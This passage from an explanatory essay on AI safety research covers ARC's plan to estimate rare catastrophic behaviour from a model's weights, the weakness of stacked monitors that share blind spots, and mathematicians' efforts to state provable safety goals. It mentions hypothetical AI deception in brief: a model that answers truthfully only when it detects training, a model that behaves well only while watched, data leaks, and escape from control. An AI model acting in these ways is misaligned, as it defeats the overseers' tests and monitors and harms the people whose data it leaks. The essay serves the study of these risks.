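The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) sets out a more ambitious plan that does try to explain the network. ARC, a research nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analysing its weights, without waiting for one to appear in a sample. Developers could then train the model until the estimate was small enough.

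ARC's rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$, a little over a billion, can be scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The true average score is very close to zero. A sampler might check 1,000 numbers, find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, and report an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts by expecting zero, because each score is about equally likely to be +1 or −1. It treats the scores as unrelated, so the 1,000 results change only their own share of the total, and the estimate becomes $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

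Reasoning of this kind is a heuristic argument. It gives an estimate, not a proof, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the parts it treats as unrelated are connected. ARC's answer is that whenever an estimate is wrong, some structure must explain the error, and adding a description of that structure will correct it. For a trained model, ARC hopes to find this structure by watching training as it happens, since it might be impossible to recover from the finished network.

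The results so far concern simple networks. For multilayer networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, with an error that is small on average over the choice of weights. *Low probability estimation*, which describes an earlier project, found that methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating small probabilities. Trained networks are harder because training gives them a lot of structure. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. It has also spent little time on what behaviour the estimate should reward, which is the definition problem again.

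If the plan worked, it would supply the step that the other theories lack. Someone who knew why a model's answers were good on the training data could predict when they would stop being good, for example if the model gives true answers only when it detects signs that it is in training. ARC's executive director uses this example in *Returning to ARC* (2026), and puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's staff obsolete at about 10%. The plan works only if explanations of a network's behaviour are not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which the director thinks is less likely than not. If the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance that this will be clear within six to twelve months, which is unusual for this kind of research programme.

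### Tests and monitoring without a theory

Many engineers think safety can do without this kind of theory. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials showed they work and someone keeps watching for side effects. The office assistant's safety also depends on the whole system, not only on the model. If the model attempts a leak in 0.03% of uses and a monitor stops 99% of attempts, a billion uses produce about 3,000 leaks instead of 300,000. A second monitor that misses one attempt in a thousand could reduce that to about three.

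The arithmetic assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation, in which two components that each fail once in *n* cases fail together once in $n^2$. Two monitors that each miss one attempt in 1,000 would then both miss one in a million. But if both monitors miss the same trick, and one attempt in 5,000 uses it, the combined rate is at least 200 times that. Monitors built from similar language models could easily share such weaknesses. Developers also have to measure a monitor's success on attempts they staged themselves, so they must still assume that tests resemble use.

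The history of bridge building gives some support to each side. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Theory was very valuable, but engineers built bridges without it and learned from the collapses. A company can likewise learn from a data leak, fix the fault and compensate its customers. The case for a theory is strongest where the first failure could be irreversible, as with a system that escapes its developers' control.

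It is also strongest where a system might behave well only because someone is watching. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that tests and training based on behaviour are not robust against that kind of deception. They are also unsure whether current methods of looking inside a model are good enough to catch such failures, and they warn that a partial explanation can produce false confidence.

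ARC's director, who has good reason to stress the limits of existing methods, gives a 20–30% chance that they fundamentally break down before AI is superhuman in every domain. If that estimate is right, tests, monitoring and better training will probably remain workable in principle, though developers could still apply them badly. A 20–30% risk of failure would be intolerable for a bridge, and it justifies funding a theory as a backup, but it doesn't justify neglecting tests and monitoring in the meantime.

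### Finding the right statement to prove

In 2026 several mathematicians set out to recruit others to the problem. Levine's September survey sorts open questions by branch of mathematics, so that specialists in logic, probability or geometry can start with familiar material. An online collection, Math for AI Safety, has many more questions.

One of the problems builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. The theorem shows that if an agent with a known goal performs well however an experimenter alters its surroundings, its choices reveal how it models the causes at work there. For example, an experimenter can vary the odds that each of two medicines will work, and infer how effective the agent thinks they are from the point at which it switches from one to the other. The theorem assumes unlimited, exact observations, and Levine asks how many ordinary experiments would be enough.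 It also assumes that the goal is known, which is a strong assumption because the goal is usually what is in doubt in a safety case, and behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its picture of the world without further assumptions.

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area and begin its first full research semester in January 2027. It plans to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman says that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and thinks mathematicians are used to working without answers.

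AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so the supply of proofs may no longer be the main constraint. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect very carefully. Levine describes a tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician meant. A proof checker would accept that proof, just as it would accept a proof that the office assistant never leaks a record word for word, even if the assistant could still leak it in paraphrase.

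AI can help with the statements to be proved as well as with the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a proposed specification, or find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, such as the paraphrased customer record. Levine reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they made sense and were relevant. During the check, Sol found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, and proposed a repair. The theorem's author, Andrew Critch, corrected the hypothesis.

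When proofs are easy to produce, researchers can also discard a bad definition sooner, because they can quickly check what follows from it. But they need a definition to test first. ARC has long wanted a method for noticing when a model produces a good answer for the wrong reason, which might have caught the agent that ran past the coin. Nobody has yet managed to state that goal as a precise conjecture, so a theorem prover can't be applied to it.

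Some of the premises are empirical. An AI system could prove that if τ is at most 1%, the assistant leaks in at most 1.03% of uses. But whether τ is at most 1% depends on what customers and attackers will send next year, so the developer can only find out by continuing to monitor the inputs.
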